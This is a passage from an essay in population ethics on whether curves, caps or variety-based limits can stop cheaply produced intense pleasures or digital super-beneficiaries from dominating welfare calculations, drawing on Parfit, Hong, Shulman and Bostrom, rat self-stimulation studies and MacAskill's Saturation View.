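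Mitrouchev has a more philosophical worry about adding up the parts of an episode regardless of what surrounds them. John gets 6 from a football match and 7 from the beer afterwards, for a total of 13. If he drinks the beer first, he gets 5 from the beer and −3 from running around on a full stomach. Kahneman's answer is that the order changes how each moment feels, and the theory counts the moments as they feel. That seems right about John's afternoon, but the total still depends only on how much time he spends at each intensity, so the ten-thousandth hour adds as much as the first if it feels the same. Anyone who prefers Haydn's life to an oyster's, however long the oyster lives, will reject the trade-offs between intensity and duration that the scale relies on. Skyrms and Narens concede in a footnote that several of their idealisations are psychologically questionable, including the assumption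 that enough of a small value always outweighs a large one.

### Moral discount or better measurement?

Suppose a person has made these trades and treats one minute of the stimulus as equal to 100 minutes of ordinary pleasure. A planner who then takes square roots scores the stimulus at 31.6 per minute and ordinary pleasure at 3.16, and so will give up a minute of the stimulus for anything over 10 ordinary minutes, when the person would have asked for more than 100. The trades already showed how much each minute was worth to that person, so the curve corrects no error. Here it is a moral discount on felt value and needs a moral defence, such as priority for the badly off or a limit on how much one mind may claim.

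Applying a curve to the strength of a physical stimulus does not necessarily discount the experience it produces. Kahneman and colleagues note that people's reports of intensity often follow a power function of physical magnitude, with an exponent that differs between senses. If pleasure grew as the square root of the current through an electrode, a hundredfold current would feel ten times as good. Taking the square root of the current would then correctly convert it to pleasure, and only a second square root would discount that pleasure.

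Self-reports may need to be stretched rather than flattened. In Mitrouchev's pain example, the ratings differ by a factor of 5/3 while the trades imply a factor of 2, so the right correction stretches the scale at the severe end. If people squeeze their most intense experiences into the last point or two of a 0–10 scale, a planner who flattens those reports compresses them a second time.

Some abuse is possible because v depends on whose trades go into it. Kahneman and colleagues intend their theory both for people evaluating past episodes and for a benevolent social planner. A planner who thinks ecstasy is overrated could build that opinion into the trades and present the result as a measurement. Taking the trades from people who have had both experiences would partly guard against this, but few people have experienced anything like the stimulus.

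### Does biology already supply a cap?

If the brain could produce only a narrow range of pleasure, a planner would hardly need to cap it. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) makes a theoretical case for a limited range. It treats happiness as a tool for ranking possible actions and asks what form of it evolution would favour. The paper's 2005 draft considers a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit, who chooses a course of action, obtains a yield y and feels happiness V(y). In the model, V has a floor and a ceiling because a finite brain can generate only so much reward, and she can't tell two actions apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount.

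Without a ceiling, a steep enough V would overcome her blurred perception, since even a slight difference in yield would make a large difference to how she felt. But when V has a limited range, making it steeper in one place leaves less room for it to rise elsewhere. Rayo and Becker show that the best V is a single step from the floor to the ceiling at some threshold yield. As her perception gets sharper, the threshold approaches the yield she should expect from her best action.

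The threshold also moves as conditions change. If last season's yield is the best predictor of this season's, she is happy only when she does at least as well as last season. If her neighbours share her good and bad weather, the threshold also depends on their average yield. On average she is no happier after a run of good seasons than after a run of bad ones.

The support for this is indirect. The model reproduces two patterns that psychologists have documented, getting used to one's circumstances and comparing oneself with others, and it fits surveys in which absolute income has little effect on happiness once basic needs are covered. But Rayo and Becker assume the ceiling rather than derive it. They set the range to run from 0 to 1 for convenience, and their results would be the same if the best experience were 10 times as intense as a mild one or 10,000 times. The sharp step is partly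 an artefact of assuming that happiness carries no penalty within its limits. In an appendix they add a penalty for straying from a normal level, and the best V becomes a smooth S-shaped curve or even a straight line.

In the model, an electrode that produced happiness directly could bypass adaptation, because the benchmark applies to the yield of fruit. Adaptation might be a better defence than the ceiling if the benchmark applied to happiness itself, since a constant thrill would then soon become the new benchmark.

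In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that the most intense pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and that people reach these extremes often enough to matter for policy. In a pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, they asked people to recall their most and second most intense pleasures and estimate how many times better the first was. They asked the same about pains. After removing likely bots, they had 97 respondents, whose median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. If each experience further down the ranking were also half as intense as the one above it, seven steps would cover a range of more than 100.

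The same people also rated these experiences from 0 to 10. The median rating was 9.6 for the most intense pleasure and 8.5 for the second most intense, which implies a ratio of only about 1.1. For pleasure, 88% of respondents described a larger ratio than their ratings implied, and for pain, 86% did. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people use most of the scale more or less evenly but compress extreme experiences into the top. Some specialised scales are explicitly built this way. Justin Schmidt, who rated insect stings from personal experience, said that ten honey bee stings equal one harvester ant sting, and ten harvester ant stings equal one bullet ant sting.

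This is thin evidence for a factor of 100. The survey measured one gap at the very top, and the rest is extrapolated. The answers depend on memory, and on each question a dozen or so people rated their second most intense experience above their most intense one. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also ran simulations in which a heavy-tailed distribution of experiences matched the answers better than a bell curve. But they first rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, so the match is evidence about the shape of the distribution, not the size of the ratios. Most importantly for a planner, "how many times worse" has no fixed meaning until it is defined by a trade a person would accept. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose a survey that would do this by asking how many fairly pleasant days a person would swap for bland ones to gain one best day ever.

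If intense feelings use more energy, natural selection should favour feelings only just strong enough to prompt the right action, which is a reason to expect a narrower range. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that many separate influences may each need room to shift a person's mood, and that in the rare cases when they all coincide, the combined feeling could go far beyond the everyday range. Neither side has measured how much energy intense feelings use.

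The intensity of experience can have both a long tail and a ceiling. A finite brain presumably has some most intense state, which could still be hundreds of times as intense as a mild pleasure. This ceiling would act as a hard cap on each moment, but an intense state would still dominate if it took few enough resources to produce.

### Rats and a reward that levels off

Brain stimulation in rats provides a rough test, because the reward signal in these experiments levels off. After Olds and Milner's 1954 experiments with lever-pressing rats, Gallistel, Simmons, Shizgal and others examined how the reward depends on the strength of the stimulation.

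*The effect of probability discounting on reward seeking* summarises the resulting "reward-mountain" model. Each pulse of current makes neurons near the electrode tip fire. Firing keeps pace with the pulses at first, then levels off above about 300 pulses per second. The reward depends on the total number of firings in a train of fixed duration. A rat is therefore indifferent between a weak current at a high frequency, which makes a few neurons fire quickly, and a strong current at a low frequency, which makes more neurons fire slowly, if the totals match. A second curve, which is S-shaped, converts the rate of firing into the intensity of the reward, and it also levels off. *Valuation of opportunity costs by rats working for rewarding electrical brain stimulation* used frequencies of up to 316 pulses per second, at which firing in the same rats still kept pace perfectly. Any levelling-off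 of reward in that range must therefore come from the second curve.

In *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model*, the rats had to hold down a lever for a set cumulative time, the "price", to earn a train of pulses lasting 1 second or 0.25 seconds. The experimenters varied the frequency and the price and recorded the share of each trial that a rat spent working. They left out the time before the first reward, when the rat could not yet know what was on offer, and counted releases of under a second as work. The equation they fitted combines two parts. The first gives the reward as a fraction of its maximum,

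R = Fᵍ/(Fᵍ + Hᵍ),

where F is the pulse frequency, H is the frequency that gives half the maximum reward, and g sets the steepness. With g = 1 this is the saturating transform x/(x + k). The second part gives the share of time spent working, measured from its lowest to its highest level:

T = Rᵃ/(Rᵃ + (P/Pₑ)ᵃ).

Here P is the price, Pₑ is the price at which a maximum reward takes up half of that range, and a is the rat's sensitivity to payoff. Dividing the numerator and denominator by (P/Pₑ)ᵃ shows that T depends on R and P only through the ratio R/P. The rat's time therefore depends on saturated reward per unit of price, much like the planner's f(r)/c. The table uses a = 3 only for illustration.

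| Price | Time working when reward is half its maximum | Time working when reward is at its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of Pₑ | 99% | 99.9% |
| Pₑ | 11% | 50% |
| Twice Pₑ | 1.5% | 11% |

At a low price, the rat spends nearly all its time at the lever, even when the reward is only half of what the brain can register. Saturation matters at high prices. R can't exceed 1 however fast the pulses come, so once the price is above Pₑ, no stimulation can raise the rat's time at the lever to halfway between its minimum and maximum. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* reports a similar pattern when researchers stimulated dopamine neurons directly with pulses of light. The time spent working fell as the frequency dropped or the price rose.

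So a saturating signal did not protect rats from a stimulus that took little work to get, though it limited how much they would work for one that took more. These experiments measured time at a lever and did not offer food as the alternative, so the evidence that the stimulus can displace food comes from the earlier self-stimulation work, where a single press delivered the current.

Kahneman and colleagues point out that the pleasure of food normally drops to zero, or turns to displeasure, when an animal keeps eating after it is full. This effect, called satiation, makes each mouthful worth less than the last. It limits ordinary pleasures but seems to be absent with the electrode. Satiation differs from saturation, in which a reward stops growing as the stimulus gets stronger but can be just as large at the next press. Homeostatic rewards for artificial agents copy satiation.

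Here too, what the rats felt has to be inferred. The R in the equation is whatever explains how a rat spends its time, so it is a decision utility in Kahneman and colleagues' sense. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy observe that wanting to repeat something and liking it are related but not identical. The two may seldom diverge much in everyday life. Mitrouchev cites a study of British households in which people's observed preferences and their reported well-being were strikingly similar on average. But that finding may not apply to rats with electrodes in their brains. Their pleasure might stop rising well before their effort does, keep rising after their effort has levelled off, or be missing altogether, and they would spend the same time at the lever in each case.

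## Does it help to cap lives or whole populations instead of moments?

When the curve applies to each moment, every new moment of stimulation starts on the steep part of the curve. Applying the curve to whole lives prevents this, because the planner adds up the moments in each life, applies the curve to each life's total, and then adds the results. Suppose someone can have a treat now, for a lifetime total of 50, or a bigger one later, for a total of 52. Waiting is better, because a rising curve never reverses the order of two totals for the same life.

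The philosopher Derek Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, introduced the prioritarian idea of giving priority to the worse off with a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish, or to a city where the other could get special treatment. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the other would from the city, yet Nagel thinks it more urgent to help the child who is worse off. Parfit observes that this judgment need not rest on a belief in equality. A prioritarian cares about a person's absolute level, regardless of whether anyone else is better off, just as people at high altitudes would find it hard to breathe even if nobody lived lower down.

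Parfit notes that Nagel, Rawls and many others take whole lives as the unit. He also compares prioritarianism with the reason utilitarians usually favour equal shares of resources, which is that an extra unit does less for someone who already has plenty. That is an empirical generalisation, and it fails for a being that turns resources into welfare with extraordinary efficiency. Prioritarians add the moral claim that "utility has diminishing marginal moral importance", which holds even where the generalisation fails.

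### Two beings and one budget

Suppose two beings share 1,000 units of resources. One gets 100 units of lifetime welfare from each unit of resources and the other gets 1, no matter how much they already have. The best split depends on the curve applied to lifetime welfare.

| Curve on each life | Share for the efficient being | Its welfare | The other's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 100% | 100,000 | 0 |
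| √w | 99% | 99,010 | 9.9 |
| ln w | 50% | 50,000 | 500 |
| −1/w | 9% | 9,091 | 909 |

The last curve has negative scores, but it rises and flattens like the others, approaching zero. The saturating curve w/(w + 10) gives almost the same split.

To derive these shares, let the efficient being get x units of resources and the other y, so that their welfare levels are kx and y, with k = 100. At the best split, moving a sliver of resources either way gains nothing, so

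k × g′(kx) = g′(y),

where g′ is the slope of the curve. Apart from constant factors, the four curves have slopes of the form w^(−η), where η measures how fast the curve flattens. If η is 1, doubling a person's welfare halves the worth of a further unit. If η is 2, it cuts that worth to a quarter. Putting this slope into the equation and rearranging gives, for any η above zero,

x/y = k^((1−η)/η).

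The square root has η = ½, so the exponent is 1 and the efficient being gets 100 times as much as the other. The logarithm has η = 1, so the exponent is 0 and the shares are equal. For −1/w, η is 2 and the efficient being gets a tenth as much as the other. It still ends up with 10 times the welfare, because the ratio of the two welfare levels is k^(1/η). As η grows without limit, the welfare levels converge and the efficient being's share falls towards 1/101 of the total.

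Prioritarianism doesn't specify a value for η. Parfit says we must simply use our judgement to decide how much benefit to the better off would outweigh a benefit to the worse off. Raising η from ½ to 2 cuts the efficient being's share of the resources from 99% to 9%, so the division depends almost entirely on that judgement.

If a hard cap instead stops any life from counting for more than 10,000, the efficient being reaches the cap with 100 units and the other gets the remaining 900. If the cap is 30, the two need only 30.3 units between them, and the planner has no reason to use the rest.

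The curve works here because each extra unit of resources goes into a life that is already further along its curve. But it affects only how resources are divided between lives. Within a life, as long as the curve rises, the best use of that life's share is still whatever produces the most welfare. If both beings can use an electrode that produces more welfare than anything else, each should put its whole share into it. A curve on lives can therefore stop one being from taking all the resources and still leave every being using the electrode.

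### When new lives are cheap

The two-being result depends on a fixed list of beings. If a planner can also create lives, the same calculation applies to lives as to moments, and the whole budget goes to whichever kind of life scores highest per unit of resources.

Copies that already exist cause the same problem. If there are n copies of the efficient being, the ratio of their combined resources to the other being's is n × k^((1−η)/η). The logarithm removes the effect of k but not of n, so ten copies get 91% of the resources and a thousand get 99.9%. Under −1/w, ten copies get half and a thousand get 99%. The curve also gives a planner a reason to make copies. Under the square root, the efficient being's 990 units score about 315 in one life and about 3,146 when split among 100 copies.

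In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) uses this to argue against most theories that rank populations by welfare. He supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much welfare. If the human's welfare is 100, each super-beneficiary's is 10,000. Taking square roots reduces these values to 10 and 100, but the ten super-beneficiaries still count for more than the human. Under this rule, replacing one human improves the world, and so does replacing the next, until no humans are left. The swap is still an improvement under a rule that ignores all welfare above the human maximum, because ten lives at that maximum count for more than one.

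A planner could restore the fixed list by giving no credit for creating anyone. But Hong explains that a strict version of this view, on which an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, would leave a great many populations incomparable. Shulman and Bostrom add that it would give people no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. The view also doesn't help once the new minds exist. Shulman and Bostrom describe a universal basic income that digital minds can claim on the same terms as humans. As those minds multiply, the equal stipend falls below what a human needs to survive. The logarithm, which ignores differences in efficiency, leads to the same equal stipend.

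### Which super-beneficiaries does a curve restrain?

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds could get far more welfare from resources than humans do. They cite Parfit's earlier remark that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human life, but not hard to imagine millions of lives. A curve on each life mainly restrains such extremely good single lives, rather than the number of lives.

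| Route | What increases | Does a curve on each life restrain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast reproduction | Number of lives | No |
| Low cost of living | Lives that a budget can support | No |
| Subjective speed | Experience within one life | Yes, if it remains one life |
| Hedonic skew | Time spent in pleasure | Yes |
| Hedonic range | Intensity of the best states | Yes |
| Inexpensive preferences | Wants satisfied at little cost | Not for newly created minds |
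| Preference strength | Weight of each want | Yes, given a common scale |
| Objective goods | Knowledge, friendship, achievement | Yes, within one life |
| Mind scale | Welfare relative to a mind's size | For giant minds, not tiny ones |

The curve may strengthen the claims of minds that reproduce quickly. Shulman and Bostrom expect that software practices applied to digital minds could produce huge numbers of short lives, with newer versions constantly replacing older ones. A mind deleted after a week has had little lifetime welfare, so a prioritarian would give high priority to extending its life. Low energy needs further strengthen these claims. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year.

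Speed looks easier to restrain. Computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. If all those years belong to one life, a single curve applies to them. But the mind might change so much over ten thousand years that it amounts to a succession of different people, and then each person gets a new curve. Hong also notes that not everyone agrees that more subjective years would mean more welfare.

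Hedonic skew and hedonic range both put more pleasure into a given life. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made our pains stronger than our pleasures, because an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce in a few moments in a fire but cannot gain as much from one meal. Designers could make pleasures as intense as the worst torments, or more intense. A curve limits how many extra resources such a mind can claim.

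Preferences are more complicated. A mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars already has what it wants, so it competes for almost no resources beyond its upkeep. The danger is that someone will fill the world with such minds. Strong preferences also bring back the problem of finding a common unit for different minds. When the list of minds is fixed, the logarithm avoids this problem, as multiplying people's totals did, because a mind gains nothing by inflating its whole scale.

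Flattening each mind's welfare can move a planner from one extreme of mind size to the other. If welfare grows faster than the resources a mind uses, the plain sum is highest with a few giant minds. Suppose, for illustration, that a mind using r units of resources has welfare r^1.5. Taking the square root gives r^0.75, so value per unit of resources falls as a mind grows, and the planner should make minds as small as possible.

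### Curves on whole populations

A curve on the size of the population deals with reproduction directly. As Greaves, in *Population axiology*, explains, Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng developed variable-value views in the 1980s, on which an extra person counts for less when the population is already large. One version scores a population by

average welfare × g(n),

where n is the number of people who ever live and g is a saturating curve. For a small population, g(n) is roughly proportional to n, and the score behaves like total welfare. For a huge one, g(n) barely changes, and the score behaves like average welfare.

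If g(n) = 1,000n/(n + 1,000), then g(n) never exceeds 1,000. A population whose average welfare is 1 therefore can't score more than 1,000, however many people it has, and 21 people with a welfare of 50 each score more than that. So the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any excellent population there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living.

But the limit applies only to population size and leaves average welfare unbounded, so intense lives become more dominant as the population grows. Suppose 10,000 super-beneficiaries have a welfare of 1,000 each, which gives a score of about 909,000. Adding 100 humans with a welfare of 50 each lowers the score to about 901,000, even if the humans use no resources. Hong makes this objection to variable-value views, and Greaves describes a harsher implication, the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding one person with a welfare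 of −1,000 instead of the 100 happy humans gives a score of about 908,900, so adding the suffering person counts as better.

Greaves also discusses "Geometrism", which Theodore Sider offered as a theoretical counterexample but did not recommend. It orders happy people from best off to worst off and gives each successive person's welfare a smaller weight, say by dividing by 1.1 each time. Adding someone with a life worth living can never make the outcome worse, and barely worthwhile lives can't add up without limit. But the rule ranks welfare levels of 100 and 20 above levels of 61 and 61, which are more equal and have a higher total. If super-beneficiaries occupy the first few thousand places, humans count for practically nothing.

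Critical-level views subtract a fixed threshold from the welfare of each extra life, so its value doesn't depend on other lives. With a threshold of 20, a life at 15 counts as −5, so no number of such lives can add up to more value than one life above the threshold. But the threshold doesn't stop lives that take few resources to create from dominating if their welfare is far above it, and raising it means more good lives count as a loss.

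Hong's solution is to add up the welfare of all humans and, separately, of all super-beneficiaries, apply a concave curve to each total, and add the results. Copies then share one curve, so making more of them no longer increases their group's claim. The two-being calculation now applies to the two groups. If the super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient, humanity gets about 0.1% of the resources with a square-root curve and half with a logarithmic one.

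If super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient as humans, the square root gives humanity 0.01%. Shulman and Bostrom proposed the same division as a compromise. A total utilitarian would think it about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. They think that from an ordinary human perspective it might also be more than 90% as desirable as giving humans everything, because a civilisation with digital minds could be so rich that even a tiny share might be enough for humans to flourish.

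The weak point of Hong's rule is the choice of groups. If each person is a group, the rule becomes prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group whose welfare is a plain total, it becomes total utilitarianism. The rule could also reward oppression. A single group with a total welfare of 1,000 scores 31.6 under the square root. If people with hair mistreat bald people slightly, so that two groups form with welfare levels of 500 and 499, the score rises to 44.7. Hong blocks this by treating populations that contain different groups as incomparable. He admits that his theory then can't imply that the oppression made things worse.

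Summing welfare within groups brings back another difficulty. Hong imagines a small group of very well-off royalty and an astronomical number of people whose lives are barely worth living. The second group's total welfare can be so large that doubling it matters less than adding one merely okay life to the royal group. He suggests that a variable-value rule within each group might help, though such rules have their own problems.

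### A cap for each ideal

Temkin's capped model also applies to whole outcomes, so that welfare, equality and freedom can each add only so much to an outcome's value. Temkin compared this to gymnastics scoring, where each element can earn only a limited number of points. The cap limits how much value someone can add by mass-producing one good. More copies of a pleasure may keep adding to total pleasure, whereas a second copy of a proof adds little knowledge. If all of a world's knowledge is worth 5,000 and pleasure has no cap, five copies of the stimulus are enough to replace that knowledge.

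With a cap of 10,000 on pleasure, ten copies of the stimulus reach the limit and use only ten of the 1,000 units of resources. The planner can spend the other 990 on knowledge, art or freedom. The cheaper the stimulus, the more resources it leaves for everything else, which is the reverse of what happened with a cap on each moment. (If the cap applied to each kind of experience instead, it could also preserve variety among pleasures.)

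A planner who caps each ideal separately has to accept some uncomfortable trades. Suppose welfare can add at most 100 to an outcome's score and equality at most 10. A vast population where everyone has the same low level of welfare might score 99 for welfare and 10 for equality. Now suppose nobody is worse off and nearly everyone is much better off, but by different amounts. Welfare might then score 99.9 and equality 3. The total falls from 109 to 102.9, so the planner has to prefer the first outcome even though almost everyone is better off in the second.

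Separate caps for low-welfare and high-welfare lives create a different problem, because they can give a planner a reason not to raise people's welfare. A large population with lives at every level could reach all the caps, but if everyone were raised to the highest level, their welfare would count under only one. A defender can avoid this by using a single cap for all welfare, since the model doesn't require a cap for each level, but that brings back the trade with equality. If a curve that approaches a limit replaces the hard cap, every improvement in welfare adds some value, but that value can still be tiny, so the curve doesn't prevent either trade.

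A planner can also multiply the components instead of adding them. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) illustrates this with a model in which value is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. A world with perfect pleasure but no autonomy then scores zero, whereas it would still get full credit for pleasure if the components were added. But multiplication also means that a serious mistake about any one factor can ruin an otherwise excellent future.

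### Bounding the value of the future

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how hard it would be to reach a "mostly-great" future, one with at least half the value of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. Their test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live freely and happily, mostly without needing to spread beyond the solar system. If value keeps growing in proportion to resources, this utopia achieves a negligible fraction of the value possible. Even a civilisation that filled the Milky Way would reach only one part in 20 billion of the best feasible value, assuming nobody used the other reachable galaxies well. It would also matter a great deal which use of resources gave the most value, whether that was a planet that lasts for an epoch or a brief experience of bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

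An upper limit on the value of the whole universe does little to change this. The universe is probably so large, and may contain so many other civilisations, that humanity can affect only a tiny part of the total. Over such a small range, a smooth curve is almost a straight line. For example, if the score is T/(T + 1 billion), where T is total value, and the universe already contains a billion units, then adding a million units improves the score 999.5 times as much as adding a thousand, compared with 1,000 times under a plain sum.

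The curve bends more noticeably if it applies only to the difference humanity makes and its limit is low enough for humanity to approach. A common-sense utopia might then be more than halfway to the limit. The most efficient state would still score highest, but choosing something else would sacrifice much less value. For example, if humanity's contribution T scores T/(T + 100), the rich experiences, with a total of 1,500, score 0.94, and the stimulus, with a total of 1,000,000, scores 0.9999. Someone who also cared slightly about variety could reasonably choose the rich experiences.

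Such a view also needs a rule for suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish between applying the curve to good and bad things separately and applying it to the good minus the bad. Suppose the curve is x/(x + 4), and one future contains 10 units of good and 1 of bad, while another contains 5 of good and none of bad.

| Method | 10 good and 1 bad | 5 good and 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Separate curves | 0.714 − 0.200 = 0.514 | 0.556 |
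| One curve on the balance | 0.692 | 0.556 |

Separate curves make small amounts of suffering very important once the value of good things is near its limit. If a star system full of good lives gets halfway to the upper limit, then a star system full of equally bad lives gets halfway to the lower one. Even in a civilisation spread across the reachable universe, one star system of bad lives would be enough to prevent a mostly-great future. A lower limit is also hard to defend, because in a world already close to it, a planner could add an enormous amount of suffering for the sake of a small amount of good.

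Applying one curve to the balance of good and bad is more forgiving than applying a curve to each separately, but it leads to what Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale tipping. If the value of a million galaxies of good lives exactly cancels that of a million galaxies of bad ones, the balance is zero and the future is no better than extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around one star then makes that future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find both versions unattractive and doubt that any plausible bounded view makes an excellent future easy to achieve. A planner worried about easily produced intense states can ask for less than that, since a bound may still reduce the value given up by preserving alternatives. But scale tipping is a serious problem for a rule that adds up all good and bad before applying the curve.

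### The Egyptology objection

Applying a curve to populations, groups or totals has the drawback that the value of adding a life depends on lives elsewhere. Parfit raised this objection to the view that the best population has the highest average welfare. On that view, if the ancient Egyptians were extremely happy, a child with a good life might lower the average, so prospective parents would need to know how happy the Egyptians were to judge whether having the child would make the world better.

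The earlier variable-value formula gives the same result. Adding a person raises the score only if their welfare is above T/(n + 1,000), where T is the total welfare of the n existing people. Suppose a child would have a welfare of 50. If the only other people who ever lived were 1,000 Egyptians with a welfare of 40 each, the threshold would be 20, so adding the child would raise the score. If the Egyptians had a welfare of 120 each, the threshold would be 60, and adding the child would lower the score.

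A separable rule avoids this by making the contribution of each life depend only on that life. Ordinary prioritarianism is separable, since adding a life with wellbeing w adds g(w) whatever happened in Egypt. But separability also brings back the problem of lives that dominate because they take few resources to create. If each kind of life always takes the same resources and no two kinds tie in value per unit of resources, a numerical rule can favour a mixture only by letting some lives affect the value of others. Any formula that avoids a monoculture under these conditions therefore also has the Egyptology problem.

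Hong accepts that past welfare matters under his group rule, but argues that this is less of a problem than it is for averages. His rule doesn't imply that adding a happy member to an existing group makes the world worse. Past welfare affects only which group has the stronger claim. Suppose Asim, an Egyptian, and Brandon, a non-Egyptian, are equally well off, and only one of them can have a chocolate bar. If earlier Egyptians enjoyed a golden age, Brandon has priority. Hong sees this sensitivity to history as an advantage because it can also support reparations to a group whose past members were oppressed, even if its present members are as well off as everyone else.

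That reply is more convincing for reparations than for the chocolate bar. Past oppression can give people a claim because of what others did to their group, but it isn't clear why Asim should lose priority because some Egyptians were happy long ago. A theory that counts only welfare can't easily distinguish the two cases.

Another response is to ignore distant lives and apply the curve only to the difference humanity makes. Alien civilisations would then not matter, though ancient Egypt still could if the rule counted humanity's whole history. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that views of this sort can violate stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the rest of the universe is worth 0 (heads) or 10 (tails). Humanity can do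 nothing, or take an action that adds 11 on heads and subtracts 10 on tails. The action gives even chances of 11 and 0, which is better than the even chances of 10 and 0 from doing nothing. But if humanity's positive contribution is capped at 5, the action scores 5 on heads and −10 on tails. Its average of −2.5 ranks below doing nothing, which scores 0.

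## Does it help to cap each kind of experience separately?

If each kind of experience has its own limit, the value of an experience also depends on what else exists, but only on similar experiences. The ten-thousandth hour at the electrode adds little because 9,999 similar hours came before it, while the world's first symphony still counts in full. The most developed proposal of this kind is the Saturation View. The philosopher William MacAskill developed it with Christian Tarsney, and Forethought published it as a draft in April 2026.

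### The monoculture problem

MacAskill compares two imaginary worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, and hardly any two of them are alike. Homogeneity has the same number of people, all exact copies of the best-off person in Variety. He judges Variety better, and Forethought's draft explains why almost every established theory of population ethics ranks Homogeneity higher.

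The reason is clear in a three-person version of Variety, with welfare levels of 98, 99 and 100. If the first two people rise to 100 and nothing else about them changes, the result is better by the Pareto principle, because two people gain and nobody loses. If copies of the third person then replace those two, the levels are still all 100. By Anonymity, the principle that only the number of people at each level matters, the world is exactly as good as before. Together, the two principles imply that Homogeneity is better than Variety. Totals, averages and prioritarian curves all satisfy both principles, so none of them can rank the varied world higher. MacAskill keeps both principles only for comparisons in which the kinds of life or experience stay the same.

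Whether to restrict them like this depends on whether variety is good in itself or merely useful. Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, tries to separate the two with a thought experiment about space colonies. A society can launch many ships whose founders are identical twins split from one set of a million embryos, or fewer ships with different founders on each. Variety could be useful here, since different founders would be a form of insurance and colonists might think less of their own projects if they knew about the near-copies. To set these benefits aside, Livermore stipulates that the identical fleet still produces more total well-being and that the colonists don't mind being copied. He thinks there is still a reason to prefer the varied fleet, just as an egalitarian sees something bad in inequality even where nobody dislikes it.

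In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Schwitzgebel (2026) asks what we would hope for on a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see. He would hope for reefs and rainforests rather than microbes alone, and for inhabitants who disagree about art and ethics. He admits he hasn't argued for this, only stated it vividly in the hope that readers already accept it.

MacAskill also argues from what people want within a single life. He thinks most of us, given an enormously long life, would choose many different wonderful experiences over reliving the best one forever, even if we were guaranteed never to get bored. Paolo Lammens, commenting on Forethought's forum post, doubts that anyone can really imagine being immune to boredom, since nothing in human experience resembles it. A commenter on Forethought's later replies to critics proposes a cleaner test, in which a person chooses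 between an amazing experience and a slightly less amazing one, with no memory of having had either. The commenter would pick the amazing one. Many people would probably agree about any one such choice and still be dismayed to learn that they had made it a billion times. MacAskill accepts that anyone who doesn't share that dismay has little reason to adopt the view.

### How the view scores a world

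The view starts from a map of all possible types of experience. An experience's type covers everything about it except how good it is, such as its mood, its content, its complexity and whether it is visual or auditory. Similar types lie close together. Each good experience adds intensity at its own place on the map, in proportion to its welfare, and a smaller amount at places nearby. Beyond a certain distance, its "reach", it adds nothing. In a slightly simplified version of Forethought's notation, the intensity at a place s is

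I(s) = Σ uᵢ × κ(dᵢ(s)/R),

where uᵢ is the welfare of experience i, dᵢ(s) is its distance from s, R is the reach, and κ falls from 1 at zero distance to 0 at the edge of the reach. A saturating curve φ with a limit of 1 converts intensity into what MacAskill calls illumination. The value of a world's good experiences is the total illumination over the whole map:

V = ∫ C(s) × φ(I(s)) ds,

where C(s) is the most that place s can contribute. Bad experiences go through the same steps separately, and the planner subtracts the result. The curve therefore lies outside the sum for experiences of one type and inside it for experiences of very different types.

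MacAskill illustrates this with a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells are types of strong experience, and the middle cell holds everything with welfare between −0.01 and 0.01. The welfare of a strong experience spreads equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, diagonally or along a side. This makes four cells for an experience in a corner and six for one in the middle of a side. A cell with intensity x then scores x/(x + 1).

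Suppose two experiences worth 3 and 5 share a corner cell, and one worth 6 occupies the side cell next to it. The first two add 8/4 = 2 to the intensity of each of four cells, and the third adds 6/6 = 1 to each of six cells, including those four. Those four cells therefore have an intensity of 3 and score 0.75 each, while the other two have an intensity of 1 and score 0.5 each, for a total of 4. A bad experience worth −4 in another corner adds one unit of negative intensity to each of four cells, which takes away 4 × 0.5 = 2 and leaves the world worth 2.

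A uniform world reaches at most six cells, so its value stays below 6 however many copies it contains, while a world that uses all eight outer types reaches every cell and its value can approach 9.

| Total welfare | All in one side cell | Spread evenly over the eight outer types |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 48 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 600 | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| Without limit | Below 6 | Below 9 |

When total welfare is low, variety makes only a modest difference. But a varied world with 20 units scores slightly more than 6, so it outranks every uniform world, even one with billions of units. Very faint experiences light only the middle cell, so a world containing only these experiences can't reach 1, and the toy model avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. The full map would be much larger. MacAskill thinks that any one type of life or experience lights only a tiny area, and that it would take trillions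 of trillions of different types to come close to the upper limit.

### Three experiences, three limits

The same idea can apply separately to the ordinary experience, the rich one and the stimulus. If one kind gives a total reward of T, it scores T/(T + 1,000), and the planner adds the three scores.

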